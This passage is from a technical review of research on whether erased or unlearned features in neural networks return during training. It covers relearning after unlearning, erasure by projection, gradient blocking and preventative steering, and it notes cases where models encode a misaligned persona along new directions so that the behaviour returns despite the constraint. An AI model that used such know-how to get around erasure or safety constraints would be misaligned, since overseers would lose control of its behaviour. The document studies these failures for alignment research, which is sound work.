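Knowledge the model had learned in a separate round of fine-tuning was easier to remove. Deeb and Roger taught the model birth years for invented people, then used unlearning methods to remove them. RMU again left most of the information recoverable, but with the other two methods the recovery rate was below 35 per cent. A control model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2 per cent accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model scored close to 100 per cent, the models unlearned with these two methods were little more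 accurate after retraining than the control.

This difference matters for a student because a supervisor-error feature may have two parts. For example, the student probably learned to recognise long answers in pretraining, and fine-tuning on weak labels then taught it to approve them. The habit of approving long answers may be easier to remove than the ability to recognise them.

Deeb and Roger also tested a case where they knew the information was still in the network. They taught it the birth years by training only the lower half, then froze that half and unlearned using only the upper half. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent on the unlearned birth years and stayed at 82 per cent on the others. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned ones to 83 per cent. An eraser that acts on a late layer leaves a student in a similar position, because the earlier layers can still hold the erased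 information.

The relearning test can miss hidden information. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, recovering some facts might not recover the others. Linear probes can miss it too. Deeb and Roger note that probes on RMU models do not reach high accuracy, although specially written prompts can still draw out the knowledge. If a probe does not find a supervisor-error feature just after erasure, that is therefore weak evidence that the feature is gone.

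### When the control stays low

In *Spectral Unlearning*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used several methods to remove a tenth of a fine-tuning dataset from language models, then retrained each model on a tenth of the removed data. Throughout relearning, they tracked a control that had trained only on the data the other models were meant to keep. They measured extraction strength, which is high when a model can reproduce the rest of an answer from a short opening.

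The control's extraction strength stayed low throughout, so the retraining data taught it little about the remaining facts. Extraction strength rebounded sharply in the model unlearned using RMU with a standard optimiser. It ended lowest among the unlearned models with negative preference optimisation, a method that lowers the probability of the unwanted answers relative to the original model, and one version stayed close to the control. So at least for facts learned in fine-tuning, an unlearned model can behave almost like one that never saw them, though a stronger test might still uncover something.

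*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) reports the same contrast from earlier work on image classifiers. For most unlearning methods, training only on the retained data restored accuracy on the forgotten data, while a model retrained without the forgotten data showed no comparable recovery.

In these tests the control can stay low because the new data contain little or no information about the missing knowledge. With weak labels the control would rise too, because a student that has never used length can learn the supervisor's rule from some long answers and apply it to all the others.

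### Wrappers, and a control that catches up

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied abilities instead of individual facts. They argue that fine-tuning usually leaves a pretrained ability in place and adds a small change on top, which they call a wrapper. The model then behaves as if the ability were gone.

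In the main experiment, a small network first learned to count letters in strings, mostly the letter *a*. It was then fine-tuned to count *b* on strings that always contained one more *b* than *a*, so it could answer every training question by counting *a* and adding one. Networks with almost no earlier practice at counting *b* did well only on strings that kept this pattern, which suggests that they used the shortcut.

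The network seemed to lose its ability to count *a*'s after fine-tuning at a low learning rate, but removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored it. A linear probe could also still recover the number of *a*'s from the activations. Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate changed the network more deeply, and probes recovered less information when the network had relied on the shortcut.

A one-time eraser merged into a student's weights resembles a wrapper because it is a small change on top of layers that still compute the feature. The experiment also suggests that a student might first acquire its supervisor's errors through a small change built on an existing ability, such as recognising length.

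Jain and colleagues then trained networks to count *a* again. When the network had practised both letters before fine-tuning, the ability returned within 100 to 1,000 steps. After the shortcut, it took about 3,000 steps. A comparison network that had learned only to count *b* needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The hidden ability therefore saved only about a third of the steps after the shortcut, but many more when the network had practised both letters.

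The clearest control is in their work on language models that write short children's stories. They trained models to write plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop, and then trained them to write twists again. The control was a model whose earlier training had included no stories with twists. When relearning began, two of the six fine-tuned models wrote twists in the same share of stories as the control, so comparing those two with the control is fairest.

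| Percentage of stories with a twist | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained away, higher learning rate | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Twists trained away, lower learning rate | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| Control, never trained on twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The models with a hidden ability were ahead at 30 and 300 steps, but the control had caught up by 3,000 steps. By that measure, the surviving information affected how soon the twists returned, and the training data determined the models' final performance. However, the control's loss never fell as low as that of the other models.

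The percentages are also rough. Nearly all are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 16 stories. The difference between 44 and 31 per cent would then be two stories. The overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure, because all six fine-tuned models were ahead of the control at both 30 and 300 steps.

One hopeful result from the counting experiment probably does not apply to weak labels. Networks with enough earlier practice at counting *b* avoided the shortcut if some of the fine-tuning strings broke the pattern. Counting *b* fitted every label, while the shortcut failed on those strings. When a supervisor makes systematic errors, the shortcut fits the labels better than the correct rule does.

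### Why harmless data can uncover knowledge

Hidden knowledge can return even when the new data don't contain it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked what kind of data brings it back. Earlier work had suggested that text on the same topic was the most effective, so text about Harry Potter would be the most likely to revive unlearned passages from the books. Yoon and colleagues found two problems with this evidence. The datasets differed in size, so training for one pass gave some models more updates than others. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when the researchers measured it.

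One study trained on every relearning dataset for the same number of steps and recorded the highest recovery reached during training. Under this comparison, data on related topics lost most of its advantage over unrelated data. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless Latin filler restored about as much of the erased knowledge as text about the characters did.

The researchers attribute the relearning to the form of the retraining sentences. They took a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors, made it forget ten of them, and tested whether it could still give the forgotten authors' full names. One retraining set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. Another asked for the full names of different authors, so its questions had the same form as the test questions but were about other people.

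Yoon and colleagues measure the similarity of two sentences by counting the fewest single-character changes that turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracting the result from one. The name questions scored 0.45 on average against the test questions, and the questions about the same authors scored 0.23. The name questions consistently revived more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods. In one setting, they restored names after a few updates, while the questions about the same authors restored none after many.

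The new questions did not contain the forgotten names, so the model must have kept those names. Yoon and colleagues also found that the name questions produced activations and gradients much closer to those of the test questions. When they reworded the facts in many ways before unlearning, training on harmless data revived less of the forgotten information.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) gives a mathematical account of such effects using a kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the model's output on another. The kernel for two examples is the dot product of their activations if only a linear readout trains, or of their gradients if the full network trains.

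Let *s* be the probability that the model's answer does not reveal the unlearned knowledge. Let q⁺ be the model's distribution over the next word in answers that will not reveal it, and q⁻ the distribution in answers that will. For one word position, and leaving out the averages over examples, a training step changes *s* in proportion to

s(1 − s) · [(q⁺ − q⁻)ᵀ K p + R]

Here *p* is the distribution of the next word in the training data, K is the kernel, and R is a rebound term that depends on the model's current predictions and the kernel, but not on the new labels. Unlearning can raise *s* without changing q⁻, so the knowledge rarely appears in the model's output but is still in the model. If harmless text is linked through K more strongly to q⁻ than to q⁺, the first term in the brackets is negative and pushes *s* down, even when the text doesn't contain the missing facts.

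The factor s(1 − s) slows the start of a feature's return. It is about 0.01 when *s* is 0.99 and 0.25 when *s* is 0.5, so the same push has 25 times the effect when *s* is 0.5. As in the two-layer model of an erased feature, a short test could therefore miss a return that has already begun.

Huang and colleagues trained language models in three rounds: towards a behaviour, away from it until they scored about the same as before, and then towards it again. Models that had spent longer in the first round relearned the behaviour faster in the third, even though all the models started that round with similar scores. This held for safe answers, broadly harmful answers and positive or negative sentiment. Two students could therefore make equally few of their supervisor's errors and still relearn them at different speeds.

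These experiments agree with the theory but do not measure the terms in the equation. The theory also assumes that the kernel stays fairly stable during fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues' account of unlearning covers only knowledge learned in fine-tuning and methods that train the model's outputs. It excludes methods that act on activations, such as RMU, and linear erasure also acts on activations.

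If the effect of sentence form extends to erased features, weak labels are well suited to reviving them, because the examples that remain in training usually have the same format as the trusted examples used to fit the eraser. Even correctly labelled examples might then help bring back an error that the eraser only hid.

### Erased image concepts after training on a dog

Image generators provide another test with harmless data. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared seven ways of making Stable Diffusion unable to draw a chosen object. They erased guns, then personalised each model with four photographs of a dog, as a user might to generate pictures of a pet. Photographs of a dog cannot teach a model to draw guns, so any renewed ability to draw them must come from what the model already contained.

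The table gives the attack success rate (the share of test prompts that still produced a gun) before personalisation and after each of three common personalisation methods.

| Erasure method | Before | DreamBooth | LoRA | Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| UCE | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| FMN | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| SPM | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
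| Co-Erasing | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| ResAlign | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| SHACE | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The rates rose in 20 of the 21 cases and stayed level in the other, but many of the increases are small. Every rate is a multiple of 0.02, as it would be with 50 prompts, so a rise of 0.02 could come from a single image. Concepts returned most clearly with ESD and Co-Erasing, which had looked almost perfect before personalisation. How well a method suppresses a concept at first is therefore a poor predictor of how long the suppression lasts.

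Tests with prompts designed to defeat the erasure gave mixed results. On one test, the rate for Co-Erasing rose from 0.10 to 0.48 after DreamBooth. On another, the rate for ESD fell from 0.47 to 0.24.

Li and colleagues, who developed SHACE, observed that some attention heads change little when people fine-tune an image generator. After someone personalises an erased model, these heads also produce outputs closer to the original model's than other heads do. Li and colleagues concluded that an erasure should not change these heads, so SHACE changes other parts of the model. They then varied which heads it protected.

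| Heads protected during erasure | Rate before | Rate after DreamBooth | Designed prompts, before | Designed prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| 20 most stable | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 30 most stable (SHACE) | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 most stable | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 30 at random | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 30 least stable | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

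Without protection, guns returned in about a third of the images. But protecting random heads, or even the least stable ones, prevented that almost as well as protecting the most stable ones. Choosing stable heads mainly made the initial erasure more resistant to designed prompts. The results are stronger evidence for limiting where the erasure makes changes than for the explanation based on stable heads.

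This suggests that where an engineer merges an eraser into a student's weights could affect how long the erasure lasts. But Li and colleagues warn that neither SHACE nor the other methods have a general guarantee when later training uses the erased concept directly. Training on weak labels with systematic errors uses the concept in this way.

### When nothing returns

A model's failure to relearn the target information does not prove that unlearning removed it cleanly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) tested whether eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each produced by a different unlearning method, regained hazardous knowledge under the same limited retraining. The study also measured how much each method changed the sensitivity of the model's loss to its weights, on text about the unwanted subject and on general text.

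| Effect of unlearning | Change on unwanted subject | Change on general text | Accuracy regained (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none (3 methods) | under 0.1% | under 1% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Mostly on the subject and its neighbours (5 methods) | 6% to 8% | 0.2% to 2% | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Damage throughout the model (3 methods) | 3% to 14% | 11% to 15% | 0 to 1.2 |

The models in the top row regained nothing because unlearning had removed almost nothing. The models in the bottom row had fallen to chance on the unwanted subject, but they also did badly on everything else. They seemed to resist relearning because they had collapsed. In the middle row, RMU regained 27 points and a variant of RMU regained 30.

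An eraser could produce the same false success in a student. If it removes the truth along with the errors, as the second round of INLP did in the four-point example, the student may stop copying its supervisor because it can no longer do the task. A test for re-emergence must therefore measure both accuracy on true labels and agreement with the supervisor's mistakes. It must also confirm that the student used the feature before the erasure, since otherwise any later use would not be a return.

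### From forgotten facts to a rewarded pattern

A fact such as a birth year exists only in the weights. If unlearning removes it, the model cannot work it out from the question. A supervisor-error feature is usually a pattern in the input, so the student can compute it again whenever an answer appears. Deeb and Roger make a related point about abilities such as coding, which are hard to divide into independent parts for training and testing. Their 88 per cent figure is therefore evidence that unlearning methods often hide knowledge, but it does not predict how much of a supervisor-error feature would return.

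The ideal control is also hard to build, because no one can pretrain a useful language model without long answers. A practical substitute is a fresh copy of the pretrained student, never trained on weak labels, put through the same eraser. Comparing its progress with that of the original erased student would show whether the earlier training on weak labels still had an effect after erasure. The comparison would not show whether the eraser had removed the ability to recognise length, because both students learned that in pretraining. Training on examples that cannot reinforce the error, such as the short answers, would partly address this limitation.

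Unlearning also has a stricter goal than erasing features during a student's training. Someone may retrain a released model at any time, so hazardous knowledge must never return. An engineer who controls a student's training only needs to keep the errors from returning before training ends. If the remaining training is short, a more thorough erasure could help by removing hidden information that would speed up relearning.

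With longer training the head start matters less, as it did for the models that wrote plot twists. The weak labels reward the error at every step, whether or not the student retained it, so a better one-time erasure will not remove that pressure. Countering it requires changing the labels, stopping training early, or keeping some constraint in place while the student learns.

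## Experiments that keep a fixed erasure in place during training

An engineer who controls a student's training can apply the eraser on every forward pass. Several researchers have tried this or something close to it, and the unwanted behaviour mostly did not appear. But in most of their experiments, the model could fit its labels without the erased feature. A student cannot fit weak labels without it, so these results are weaker evidence that the method would work for a student.

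### Retraining a classifier after removing gender

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built a task in which gender perfectly predicts the training labels. Using biographies of male professors and female nurses, they trained a linear classifier to predict profession from the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, and found that it had mostly learned gender.

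To remove gender, Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of features, with only a few active at once. They found 67 features that mattered to the classifier, read the text that activated each one, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. They ablated those 55 by setting them to zero, then retrained the classifier on the same biased data with the ablation still in place.

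| | Predictions that match profession (%) | Predictions that match gender (%) | Accuracy in the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After ablation | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Because the four groups are equally large, the first two columns also give the accuracy for people who break the training pattern (female professors and male nurses). Their accuracy rose from 24.5 per cent to 84.5 after ablation and 91.1 after retraining. For people who fit the pattern, accuracy fell from 99.3 per cent to 92.5 after ablation, then rose to 95.1 after retraining. Retraining on biased labels halved the gap left after ablation, from 8 points to 4, and there was no sign that the classifier was relearning gender.

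Marks and colleagues retrained only the linear classifier and kept the language model frozen, so no layer could learn to restore gender information to the activations. The experiment therefore resembles erasing once and freezing the representation, and it doesn't test a student whose layers can change.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the same task on larger models in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. They compared SHIFT, the method of Marks and colleagues, with their own CircuitLasso, which chooses candidate features by sparse regression. Each cell gives the figure after ablation, then the figure after retraining the classifier.

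| Model and method | Matches profession (%) | Matches gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT | 72.8 → 94.2 | 51.6 → 52.4 | 43.7 → 92.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, SHIFT | 77.1 → 96.0 | 52.8 → 51.3 | 67.9 → 90.3 |
| Pythia-70M, CircuitLasso | 90.5 → 94.2 | 50.1 → 50.6 | 75.8 → 88.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, CircuitLasso | 77.5 → 95.1 | 50.7 → 52.8 | 50.5 → 92.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso | 81.5 → 96.9 | 50.3 → 50.5 | 69.8 → 91.5 |

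Retraining matters much more in the Gemma models. Ablation alone raised their profession accuracy by only 3 to 11 points, and retraining added another 15 to 21. The match with gender rose in four of the five rows, but never by more than about 2 points, so any return of gender was small. Yin and colleagues also tested a classifier that uses only each biography's similarity to a list of job-related words. Without any ablation, it reached 90.1 per cent on Gemma-2-2B and 94.7 on Gemma-2-9B, so choosing the inputs carefully achieves most of what ablation and retraining do.

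Results also depend on how well the autoencoder captures the unwanted feature. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) adapted the autoencoders to text resembling the biographies and reported a 12.5 per cent increase in worst-group accuracy. Unlike Marks and colleagues, they used gender labels to choose which features to ablate.

### Projecting activations while a language model trains

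A harder test keeps the erasure in place while the layers of a language model change. Researchers have run this test on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated questions.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 48-layer chat model, on reckless financial advice. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small adapter matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. Before fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read identical answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Nadaf used the differences in the model's activations to find up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30, and calls these directions a persona subspace.

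During fine-tuning, every forward pass replaced the activation *h* at those three layers with

h − QQᵀh

where the columns of *Q* are the persona directions. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, so the results show what the weights had learned in its presence.

Another language model scored the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The last column shows how often the model still gave reckless financial advice.

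| During fine-tuning | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions (%) | Reckless financial advice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No projection | 27.7 | 90.2 |
| Persona subspace projected out | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random subspace projected out | 27.5 | 89.4 |
| No projection, two epochs | 25.3 | 83.6 |
| Persona subspace projected out, two epochs | 0.02 | 0.0 |

The effect also held when the training data were about extreme sports. It held too when the persona directions no longer overlapped with the model's usual assistant character, so a general loss of that character is unlikely to explain the effect.

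The random subspace had the same number of directions at the same layers, but the model probably used them much less. Nadaf drew only one random subspace and did not test one that the model uses as heavily as the erased subspace. The control therefore rules out the idea that deleting any four directions would have the same effect, but deleting four that the model uses heavily still might.

The same projection was less effective when Nadaf applied it to a model that was already misaligned, lowering the rate only from 27.9 to 17.7 per cent. *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) describes a similar contrast in small models that had learned to write vulnerable code from examples marked "do not use". Setting four autoencoder features to zero while the model wrote code left 88 per cent of its outputs vulnerable, but doing so during fine-tuning reduced the rate to zero. Enkhbayar gives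 few details of this experiment and no comparison with random features.

These results seem to conflict with those of Fel and colleagues, whose small network rebuilt an erased feature within 100 steps of training with a fixed projection. However, Fel and colleagues trained a probe on the activations, whereas Nadaf measured behaviour. The chat model may have encoded the reckless persona in another direction without expressing it in its answers. Fel and colleagues' network also already relied on the feature when they erased it. Nadaf's model had not yet learned to give reckless advice, so there was no earlier behaviour to restore when the projection was switched off.

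Softer constraints have done worse. According to Nadaf, Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised a model for using features linked to misalignment, and the misalignment returned in the second epoch. Chen and colleagues penalised use of a trait's direction, and the model represented the trait along other directions. A model can still use a penalised feature if the gain on its labels outweighs the penalty, whereas a projection makes the feature's direction unusable however large the gain.

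### Why gradient projection gives conflicting results

Nadaf also tried gradient projection with the same persona directions, removing at every step the part of the update that would write along any of them (up to 12 in total). The adapters in this version covered only the two kinds of matrix that write into the residual stream. The misalignment rate was 26.6 per cent, against 26.7 for an unfiltered run with the same adapters. Reckless financial advice also persisted, at 81.9 per cent against 80.1.

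One likely reason is that a model can change what it represents along a direction without writing to that direction. Suppose a frozen layer adds half of coordinate A to coordinate B, and gradient projection stops the trainable weights from writing to B. If training adds 2 units to A, the frozen layer will add 1 unit to B. An activation projection placed after the frozen layer would remove that unit, because it deletes whatever is in B, whatever its source.

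Consistent with this explanation, the model still became misaligned, at a rate of 11.5 per cent, when Nadaf kept only the updates along the persona directions. Updates along those directions can therefore produce misalignment, but they are not necessary for it.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues had more success with their form of gradient projection, called GRASP. They fine-tune a model once without protection and, for each weight matrix, find the single pair of input and output directions that accounts for most of the change. They then discard that model and fine-tune the original model again on the same data, blocking changes along each pair. The next table shows their results for a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained on insecure code. It also includes a version that finds its direction by comparing the model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers.

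| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers only (%) | Misaligned, all answers (%) | Insecure code on request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4.0 | 59.1 | 93.9 |
| Direction from activations, 1 epoch | 0.6 | 1.0 | 78.8 |
| Direction from activations, 2 epochs | 3.3 | 9.8 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.3 |

When the direction came from activations, the protection worked for one epoch and then largely failed among coherent answers. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute this to the model encoding the persona along new directions, although misalignment rates alone can't establish how the model got around the constraint. This is one of the clearest examples of an unwanted behaviour returning while the constraint against it was still in place.

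GRASP's other results are less complete. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, it cut misaligned answers from 2.7 to 0.5 per cent, or from about 22 to about 4 of 800 test answers. Removing the same kind of direction from the activations left 1.3 per cent, or about 10 answers, so the difference between the two methods could be chance. In a model trained on mostly right-leaning financial posts, GRASP removed 55 per cent of the drift to the right on other political topics.

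*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) reports the clearest result, in a much simpler network. Kitkana and Arora trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits and gave it three extra outputs unrelated to digits. A student with the same initial weights then learned to copy only those three outputs, on images of random noise. The student still learned to recognise real digits with 55.3 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 per cent by chance. This transfer of an ability through unrelated data is called subliminal learning.

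To block it, they computed two gradients at each step: *g*, for copying the extra outputs, and *t*, for recognising digits in a labelled set. Whenever the two pointed partly the same way, they replaced *g* with

g − [(g · t) ÷ ‖t‖²] t

The new gradient is at right angles to *t*, so a small enough step along it barely changes how well the student recognises digits. Average accuracy over 100 runs fell to 10.1 per cent, and the student copied the extra outputs as well as before. A gentler method, which kept the student close to its starting point early in training and then loosened that constraint, left accuracy at 49.0 per cent. The student learned digits faster as the constraint weakened.

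The three experiments block quite different things:

| | Nadaf | Gilligan-Lee and colleagues | Kitkana and Arora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 14-billion-parameter chat model | Language models with 32 and 1.5 billion parameters | Digit classifier with two hidden layers |
| Source of the direction | Activations before fine-tuning | Weight changes in an earlier fine-tune on the same data | Gradient on labelled digits, recomputed during training |
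| Weights covered | Two kinds of matrix | Seven kinds of matrix in every layer | All weights |
| Updates blocked | Any that write along up to 12 directions | One input–output pair per matrix | One direction in the space of all weights |
| Unwanted behaviour | 26.7% → 26.6% | 4.0% → 0.0% and 2.7% → 0.5% | 55.3% → 10.1%, about chance |

The source of the direction is a better explanation for the clash than the amount of blocking, because Nadaf's filter stopped far more kinds of update in each matrix it covered than GRASP, which blocks only one pair. Nadaf's directions show where the persona appears in the activations, whereas GRASP's show how training changed the weights to produce it, including any indirect routes. Kitkana and Arora use the gradient of the unwanted ability, which accounts for every route through the network for a small step. The failure of the activation-based direction in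 the 32-billion-parameter model supports this explanation, because that test changed only the way of choosing the direction.

But in another test, Nadaf took eight directions from the weight changes of three models that were already misaligned, and stopped a new fine-tune from writing along them. The misalignment rate fell only from 22.6 to 20.9 per cent, with about 700 answers behind each figure, so directions from weight changes are not enough by themselves. Nadaf's directions came from other models and were shared across many layers, while GRASP gives each matrix its own pair from a fine-tune on the same data. Nobody has yet compared the two choices in one model, so differences in model, task or coverage could also explain the different results.

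For a student trained on weak labels, a probe for supervisor errors would give the same kind of direction that failed in both language-model experiments. That direction may work better with activation projection than with gradient projection.

### Supplying the unwanted feature during training

Preventative steering adds an unwanted trait's direction to the activations during fine-tuning, rather than removing it, and stops adding it when training ends. Because the added direction already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the model's weights. Chen and colleagues proposed the method for traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

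The small model from earlier shows why this could work. The weak label is t + c·e, where *t* is the truth and *e* the supervisor's error, and *b* is how much of the error the student has learned. If someone supplies an amount *k* of the error during training, *b* changes with training time *s* as

db/ds = c − k − b

and settles at c − k. With c = 0.5, supplying the full 0.5 leaves *b* at zero and lets the training loss fall to zero as well. Supplying 0.3 leaves the student with 0.2 of the error once the help stops. Projecting out *e* supplies nothing, so the reward for learning the error remains.

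Subtracting the direction makes matters worse. With k = −0.3, *b* rises to 0.8, because the student has to compensate for the subtraction as well as fit the label. Nadaf cites an example from Drake and Eberstadt, who steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a misaligned persona during fine-tuning and found that misalignment rose from 24 to 51 per cent. They give the same explanation, but they ran each version only once.

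Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested whether the method changes anything besides its target. They fine-tuned three chat models on data that taught either hallucination (making up facts) or sycophancy, adding the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. Without steering, the models scored 89 to 100 per cent for the trait they had learned. The last column shows how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, without steering and at full strength.

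| Trait | Model | Trait score at full strength (%) | Harmful requests fulfilled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6 | 61.0 → 22.0 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3 | 72.3 → 4.4 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0 | 91.2 → 6.3 |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9 | 8.2 → 11.9 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8 | 20 → 14 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4 | 48 → 48 |

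Steering suppressed the traits only partly, and in the hallucination runs it changed refusals far more than hallucination. Most of the change in refusals came at steering strengths of up to 1.25, when the models still scored above 96 per cent for hallucination. Tang and colleagues suggest that training on the hallucination data weakened the models' refusals, and that steering partly prevented this. The effects of sycophancy steering were smaller and less consistent. On Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench results did not change, but compliance with unsafe requests on another test rose from 42 to 59 per cent.

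General knowledge and coherence barely changed, so the usual checks for damage would not have detected these effects. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small sycophancy effects are uncertain, but the drops of 39 to 85 points in the hallucination runs are too large to dismiss.

Adapting the method to weak labels would take more than one fixed vector. The same vector works for a trait such as sycophancy because the trait runs through all the training examples, but a supervisor's errors differ from example to example. In the 1,000-answer case, where the supervisor approves every long answer, an engineer would have to add the vector only to long answers. If nobody knows that length is the cause, the engineer needs another way to predict where the supervisor is wrong and in which direction. A bad prediction does harm because the student will learn to compensate for it and will keep doing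 so after the vector is removed.

### Can the student fit its labels without the erased feature?

In most of these experiments, the constraint had to keep out a feature that the model did not need for fitting its training data. Every professor in Marks and colleagues' training set was a man and every nurse a woman, so the model could get every label right from the profession alone. Kitkana and Arora's student had to match only the three extra outputs, which did not require recognising digits.

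When weak labels contain systematic errors, the student can remove part of its loss only by predicting the supervisor's mistakes, no matter how long it trains. Training on these labels therefore keeps favoring any change that recovers the erased feature.

Even a frozen model may be less safe than Marks and colleagues' result suggests. Their autoencoders left 1 to 15 per cent of the variation in the activations unexplained, and the ablation did not touch that part, so traces of gender may have survived. Using them would have barely improved the classifier's fit, because profession already fitted the labels. If the training set had also contained male nurses labelled as professors, any remaining trace of gender would have helped the classifier fit those labels.

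Suppose an eraser leaves the supervisor's error in a frozen student's activations at a fraction ε of its original strength. The readout has to put a large weight on the trace to use it, and *b* follows

db/ds = ε²(c − b)

At ε = 0.1, half the error returns after about 6,900 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, compared with 69 steps when the feature is intact. Incomplete erasure still greatly delays the error's return in this model, though AdamW could shorten the delay.

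GRASP depends on a similar condition. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that the model doesn't need the unwanted factor to do the task well. They also assume that the factor pushes the weights harder than the task does, which is how they can identify it without labels. Ignoring sampling noise, they prove that the overlap between the pair of directions they find and the true pair is at least

1 − 2m ÷ (α√r)

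where α is the strength of the unwanted part of the average gradient, *m* is the strength of the task part, and *r* is the number of directions over which the task is spread. If α is twice *m* and the task uses 16 directions, the overlap is at least 0.75. If the two parts are equally strong and the task uses only one direction, the formula gives −1, which guarantees nothing.

A yes-or-no task may well be close to that second case, because a pretrained student that already represents which answers are right may need only a small, concentrated change to output them. The largest weight change from training on weak labels could then be the one that teaches the student to answer correctly. Blocking it would hurt the student's performance on the task without removing the errors learned from the supervisor. An engineer would need trusted labels to tell whether a change teaches correct answers or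 the supervisor's errors.

Kitkana and Arora's projection would also behave differently with weak labels. In their experiment, the average cosine similarity between the two gradients was only 0.0075. Removing the overlap reduces progress on the training data by a fraction equal to the square of the cosine, here less than 0.01 per cent. With weak labels, the overlap should grow as the student learns the truth, because more and more of the training signal then comes from the supervisor's mistakes. Blocking that part of the signal would stop most further progress on the weak labels.

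Nadaf's activation projection is probably the closest match to weak labels, because the reckless advice in the training data seems to require the reckless persona. The model did not give such advice after training, which could mean that the constraint held even though the data rewarded breaking it. But Nadaf scored financial advice on the same alignment scale as everything else, so anything that made the model's answers better aligned in general would have produced the same result. Nadaf acknowledges this problem.

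Alternatively, the model may have learned to give reckless advice in a way that worked only with the projection on, and lost that ability when Nadaf switched the projection off. Testing the model with the projection still on, and checking whether its training loss fell as far as usual, would help to separate the two explanations. The difference matters for a student because under the first explanation a fixed eraser can keep working even when the labels favor the erased feature, while under the second the student learns to work around it.

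Nadaf's data were also simpler because they consisted entirely of bad advice, so a model that learned nothing from them was a success. Weak labels are mostly right, and a student has to learn from the correct ones while ignoring the rest. If a fixed eraser works well, the student's loss on the weak labels should fall at first and then level off at the value for a student that predicts only the truth. If the loss keeps falling past that value on weak labels held out of training, where memorising individual examples can't help, the student has probably found another way to predict its supervisor's mistakes.

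## Refitting the eraser during training and erasing at every layer

A student trained with a fixed eraser can relearn its supervisor's errors by encoding them in a direction the eraser does not cover. One remedy is to keep refitting the eraser to the student's current activations until training ends. This removes a feature that has moved to a new direction, but in some experiments it also led the student to encode the feature in a form that no linear eraser can remove. Refitting also requires examples where the supervisor is known to be wrong.

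### Why a fitted eraser goes stale

Let *z* be the student's activations and *e* the supervisor's signed error. A linear eraser P works because it removes every direction in which the two are correlated, so P · Cov(z, e) = 0. If training changes the activations from z to z + Δ, the covariance after the eraser becomes

P · Cov(Δ, e)

This stays at zero only if the change Δ is uncorrelated with the error, or correlated with it only along directions that P already removes. Training on weak labels favors changes that correlate with the error.

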